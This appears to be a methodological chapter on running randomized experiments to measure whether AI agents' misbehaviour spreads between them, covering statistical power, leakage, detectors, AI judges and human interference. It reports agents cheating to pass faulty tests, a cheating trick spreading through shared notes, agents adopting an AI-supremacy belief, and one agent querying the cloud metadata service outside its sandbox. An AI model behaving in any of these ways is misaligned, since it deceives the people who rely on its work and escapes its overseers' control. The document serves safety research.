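| Groups in each condition | Agents per group | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 5% |
| 10 | 40 | 21% |
| 20 | 20 | 85% |

Pilot rates are uncertain. If the trick catches on in 3 of 10 pilot groups, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the company should also calculate power for rates well below 30%.

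### What cheap repeated runs allow

A company can return all its agents to their starting state and repeat an experiment, which researchers cannot do in a trial with villages.

The company can run each task under both conditions, with fresh agents for each run. If the task accounts for three quarters of the variance between groups, comparing the two runs of each task cuts the variance of the difference to a quarter, so the company needs a quarter as many groups. The randomization test then has to swap labels only within pairs, and a two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

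The company can also rehearse the whole experiment with harmless text in place of every seed. Over many rehearsals, about 5% should give p-values below 0.05. A much higher share means the analysis is wrong or something else differs between the conditions.

If a small experiment gives a suggestive result, the company can repeat it on new groups within days. It should not keep adding groups until the result becomes significant, because testing at the 0.05 level after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Requiring a p-value below 0.01 at each of the five tests keeps the overall chance below 5%.

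Repeated runs of one task cannot show what happens on other tasks. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating was common on one problem and absent on the other, which more runs of the first problem would not have revealed. A company that wants to know how agents behave on coding tasks in general therefore has to sample many tasks as well as many groups.

### When the test finds nothing

A p-value above 0.05 may mean that the behaviour does not spread or that the experiment was too small to detect it. To tell which, the company needs a confidence interval and the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest spillover that would change what the company does. It should choose this effect size before seeing the data.

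Suppose 20 seeded and 20 control groups give an estimated spillover of 2 points with a standard error of 2.2. The p-value is 0.36, and the 95% interval runs from −2.3 to 6.3 points. This interval rules out spillovers of 8 points or more, but the result is inconclusive if the company cares about a spillover of 3 points. With a standard deviation of 7 points in both sets of groups and no true spillover, the company would need about 86 groups in each set for an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point spillover.

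The smallest effect worth detecting may be smaller than it first seems. In a group of 20 agents with one seeded, a spillover of 5 percentage points means about one extra case among the other 19. If the seeded agent always uses the trick, each original case produces roughly one more.

Randomization tests can also produce intervals for the size of a spillover. The analyst supposes that the spillover is, for example, 3 points, subtracts 3 points from the outcomes that spillover could have affected, and tests whether any effect remains. The interval contains every value that the test does not reject. Basse and colleagues used this method for the Philadelphia letters and estimated that the spillover reduced a sibling's absences by about 1 day, with a typical 95% interval of 0.34 to 1.70 days.

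This method assumes that the spillover is the same for every unit. Aronow and colleagues note that exact tests generally need strong assumptions of this kind to yield intervals. Contagion probably violates this assumption, since it may add eight cases to one group and none to the next. With enough groups, an interval based on the standard error of the group averages is safer.

When no group shows the behaviour, the standard error is zero and that interval fails. The company can instead calculate the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases. This limit is 13.9% for 20 seeded groups, the same as for Wu and colleagues' 20 legitimate tasks. It falls to 4.9% with 60 groups and to 1% with about 300, if none of them shows the behaviour.

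## Faults that imitate or hide spillover

A randomization test accounts for chance differences between the treated and control groups, but not for mistakes in running the experiment. If the control groups could read the planted notes, or a detector counted warnings about the trick as uses of it, the estimate would be wrong even with a small p-value, and adding groups would make it more precise without correcting it.

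### Leakage into the control groups

Leakage into the control groups makes spread look weaker than it is. In the two-stage example, the estimated spillover fell from 12 percentage points to 9 when the trick reached the control groups through a shared repository. If the response is linear, the control groups got a quarter as much exposure as the seeded groups, which raised their rate by a quarter of the 12 points, from 6% to 9%.

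The effect on an agent may be far from proportional to the number of examples it sees. In Vaid's planted records, the first accepted cheat had nearly all of the effect on gpt-5.6-luna agents. If treated agents saw three cheats and one leaked to each control agent, the estimated effect would be 4 points instead of 56. If agents copied a behaviour only after several examples, the same leak might not change the estimate. Knowing the size of a leak is therefore not enough for the company to correct for it.

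One sign of a leak is that control groups use the trick more than groups with no possible contact. The company could run extra control groups with their own repository and machines. If these stayed at 6% while the ordinary controls reached 9%, the leak would account for the 3 points. But if both kinds of group have a standard deviation of 7 points, detecting that difference reliably would take about 85 groups of each kind.

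Searching the control agents' inputs for unique strings takes less work, because one match proves a leak. But finding no match proves little, since every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own code. A store that the company forgets to reset also leaks information from one run into the next.

### Conditions that drift apart

Suppose the company runs its control groups one week and its seeded groups the next. In between, the provider updates the model, and the rate at which agents use the trick without any seeds rises from 6% to 10%. The update adds about 4 percentage points to the apparent spillover. An update that lowered this rate would hide some of the real spillover.

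Zheng and colleagues disclose a possible case of this in their comparison of talking and non-talking agents. For the model they list as DeepSeek-V3, the talking agents used a model the provider called "deepseek-chat", and the others used "deepseek-v4-flash". The researchers had not recorded the exact versions, so the measured effect of talking, which averaged 0.125 across the two scenarios, may partly reflect a difference between models.

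That result is also one of the five positive averages behind their combined p-value of 0.031. Without DeepSeek, all four remaining averages are positive, and the p-value rises to 1/16, or 0.063. The main results do not depend on the DeepSeek comparison, because they come from a Qwen model on the researchers' own servers. But in those experiments, the agents that wrote alone ran on a different server configuration, which could have slightly changed the model's output.

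Running all conditions at the same time, in random order, prevents most of these problems. The company should request a fixed version of the model, as Vaid did, because a provider can change which model a general name refers to. The company should also save every prompt and compare the text between conditions, since one stray sentence about how the system accepts work can cause much of the cheating. Repeating one unchanged condition throughout the experiment can reveal an unannounced update, because that condition's rate would shift.

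### Detectors and judges

A detector's errors are most harmful when they differ between conditions. Suppose the trick has not spread, and 6% of unseeded agents use it in both seeded and control groups. The detector searches everything an agent writes for the trick's code. In the seeded groups, 15% of the honest agents quote that code to warn their colleagues. The detector then flags 6% + 0.94 × 15%, or about 20%, of unseeded agents in the seeded groups and 6% in the control groups, which produces a false spillover of 14 points.

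To avoid this, the company should count what agents do instead of what they mention. In most of Vaid's experiments, a program first flagged submissions that looked like cheats. Language models given a written definition of cheating then judged all the flagged submissions and a random 10% of the rest, in shuffled order and with the condition hidden. In the first experiment, 78% of the flagged submissions were cheats. After Vaid revised the program, that share was between 99.4% and 100% in the next six experiments.

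A program with high precision can still miss cheats. If it missed half of them in the two-stage example, the company would see rates of 9% and 3% instead of 18% and 6%, and the spillover would seem half as large. Reading a random sample of unflagged submissions shows roughly how many cheats the program misses.

An AI judge that knows the condition might interpret ambiguous code from a seeded group as cheating more often. Hiding the group's label may not be enough, because a full transcript can include the planted notes. It is safer to give the judge only the agent's own work. The company can check this by asking the judge to guess the condition of submissions known to be honest. If it guesses much better than chance, the material still reveals the condition.

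Papadopoulos and colleagues found that judging whole transcripts was noisy, so in their coding teams they instead scored each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3. They counted an agent as converted only if it scored 3, which meant the file clearly advocated the idea. This threshold excludes agents that only mention the idea, but it also misses any that adopt it without writing it down. In the test of an idea about AI welfare, DeepSeek V3.2 agents did not write to memory, apparently because of limited ability, so their low score is not evidence of resistance.

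An idea can also change as it spreads. In some of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, agents kept passing on a message just as successfully while its original content faded. A demand for AI rights, for example, turned into a general promise to treat other minds as real. A detector for the original demand would have wrongly shown the spread dying out.

Noise in the measure can hide an effect. Zheng and colleagues found that when GLM-4.7-Flash answered the same personality questionnaire twice with an identical prompt, its scores changed by a total of 4.85 points. Random answers would have changed by 5.67 points, and GPT-4.1-mini's changed by 0.55. An effect of about 0.9, the size found in the main model, would be hard to detect with answers as unstable as GLM's. Measuring agents twice without treatment shows whether an outcome is stable enough to use.

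The company can also mistake biased routing for spillover if it counts programs instead of agents. Hu and colleagues found that cheating can bias the routing of tasks towards agents that cheat. Suppose 2 of 20 agents cheat, and the scheduler gives each of them three times as much work as each of the others. A quarter of all programs are then cheats, although only a tenth of the agents cheat and none has influenced another.

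### A simulator module that produced the effect

The software that runs the agents can also create an effect. *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) describes an example from a simulator whose agents were not language models. Each agent produced a probability distribution over ten categories of output. Liu measured how far each distribution was from an even spread, then divided the average distance by the average for isolated agents that handled text. A ratio above 1 was supposed to mean that interaction had amplified the agents' leanings.

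Communicating groups that handled text had an average ratio of 0.84, and those that handled images had one of 1.40. But one module of the simulator ran only for images, and it added noise and a small shift to each agent's distribution. When Liu disabled this module and kept the random seeds the same, the average for images fell to 0.87, while the average for text did not change. Liu also tested image agents that could not communicate:

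| | Module on | Module off |
|---|---|---|
| Image agents that communicate | 1.36 to 1.43 | 0.81 to 0.90 |
| Image agents in isolation | 1.48 to 1.55 | 0.95 to 1.03 |

The original comparison was misleading because it used isolated text agents as the baseline for image agents. With the module on, isolated agents had higher ratios to that baseline than communicating ones, so communication cannot explain the apparent amplification. With isolated image agents as the baseline, the communicating groups have an average ratio of about 0.92.

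Liu recommends a similar check for any claim that a behaviour emerges from interaction. A researcher lists the modules that could produce the behaviour by design, disables them while keeping everything else fixed, and measures again. If the effect disappears, those modules produced it.

Liu then tested GPT-4o-mini and found a ratio of 1.72 with real images, compared with 1.02 for text, and takes this as support for the simulator's original prediction. However, the baseline was again isolated text agents, and the paper reports no results for isolated image agents using the real model, so the images alone may have raised the ratio. The software also created the communication artificially by moving each agent's distribution 30% of the way towards the group average at every third step, which makes agents more alike whether or not they would respond to each other.

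The company could make a similar mistake with a program that summarizes shared notes files. If the summaries left out the rule against the trick, agents with shared files might cheat more even if no colleague had used the trick. Running the same program on private files would remove this difference.

### People among the agents

Some of the apparent agents on an open platform may be people. Li reports that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have, and that a security flaw let people post directly as any agent. A separate team, Li and colleagues, nevertheless assumed in their study of socialization on Moltbook that no humans took part in the interactions.

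People who steer agents unobserved can distort even a randomized experiment. Suppose someone with agents in both conditions reads about the trick in a seeded group and suggests it to an agent in a control group. This is another leak, and it makes the spillover look smaller. If the person instead passes the trick between agents in the same seeded group, the spillover looks larger than the agents alone would produce. Putting all of one owner's agents in the same condition prevents the first problem but not the second.

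Posting times can help identify accounts with human involvement. Li divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 14 and 1 hours have the same average but give a ratio well above 1. Li treats accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. About 30% of the accounts fall in between.

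An experimenter can estimate a treatment's separate effects on people and bots without knowing which accounts are human. Overman and colleagues start with a probability that each account is a person, and compare sets of accounts with different proportions of people and bots. Suppose a treatment raises people's engagement by 0.5 discussions and lowers bots' engagement by 0.4. In a set of accounts that is 80% people, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32. In a set that is 20% people, it is −0.22. A line through these two points gives 0.5 at 100% people and −0.4 at 100% bots.

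The full method combines this with causal message passing, which allows for accounts that influence each other. Overman and colleagues tested it on their simulated dating forum, where the treatment's true effect on the "people" was 0.505. The average error was 0.037 with one of the three classifiers they tried. Dropping the accounts that were probably bots and comparing the remaining treated and untreated accounts gave an estimate near zero, probably because those accounts still influenced each other.

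The probabilities have to be accurate. In the example above, if the sets assumed to be 80% and 20% people were actually 95% and 5% people, the line would give an effect on people of 0.725 instead of 0.5.

The company knows which participants are agents, but its engineers could still interfere. An engineer who notices the trick in one notes file might fix the faulty test for every group. The company should log every change its staff make during the experiment.

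### Realism and harmless stand-ins

A well-run experiment can still produce an estimate of spread that does not apply to deployed agents. Planted examples can be too weak, as when agents rarely copied the cheats that Vaid's experimenters wrote. Frozen examples also lack the persuasive comments that built up in the chains of Hu and colleagues. The optimized messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues used could instead exaggerate spread. But the messages developed for coding teams spread inconsistently in chains of agents that lost their context between meetings, so the researchers had to develop new ones for that set-up.

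A laboratory test on idle agents could overstate the spread among busy ones, because Papadopoulos and colleagues found that idle agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible. The company should give the test agents the same tools and workload as its deployed agents.

Making an experiment more realistic can make it more dangerous. Researchers can reduce the risk by working in an isolated environment and studying a harmless behaviour in place of the one they worry about. For example, the company could seed some agents with the habit of ending every commit message with a particular unusual word. This habit is easy to detect and would almost never arise on its own, so even one case in a control group would suggest a leak.

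The drawback of testing with harmless ideas is that models may respond differently to harmful ones. In the coding teams, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up a devotion to whales but not a belief in AI supremacy, which did spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents. If the researchers had tested only the devotion to whales, they could have concluded that both models would spread harmful ideas too.

A harmful behaviour may also spread further than its stand-in. For example, a trick for passing a faulty test might spread further than an odd word in a commit message, because only the trick solves a problem for the agent that copies it. A stand-in is therefore better for finding open channels than for predicting how far a harmful behaviour would spread. Vaid's task is a useful compromise, because cheating broke an explicit rule but each agent worked in a private copy of a programming problem.

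The experimenter also has to test whether the agents are isolated. In one of 20 trials with the AI supremacy message, an agent sent a command to the cloud provider's metadata service, which holds information about the machine running the sandbox. Papadopoulos and colleagues report no real-world harm, but the list of possible channels for spillover should include the host system as well as the agents' files and messages.

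### Questions to ask of a published claim

1. What, if anything, did the researchers randomize? The claim in *MoltNet* that conflict is contagious fails at this question.
2. How many separate groups or populations did they run, and did their analysis treat each as one observation?
3. Could the control agents have reached the same content by another route, and did anyone check?
4. Did all conditions run at the same time, with the same recorded model version and prompts that differed only as intended?
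5. Did the researchers count actions or mentions, and did the judges know the condition?
6. Does the effect remain when the agents cannot communicate?
7. Could people have posted, prompted agents or changed the task during the experiment?
8. Who wrote the planted content, and was it the behaviour of concern or a stand-in?
9. If the study found no spread, did the seeded agents show the behaviour, did other agents encounter it, and how large an effect does the confidence interval still allow?
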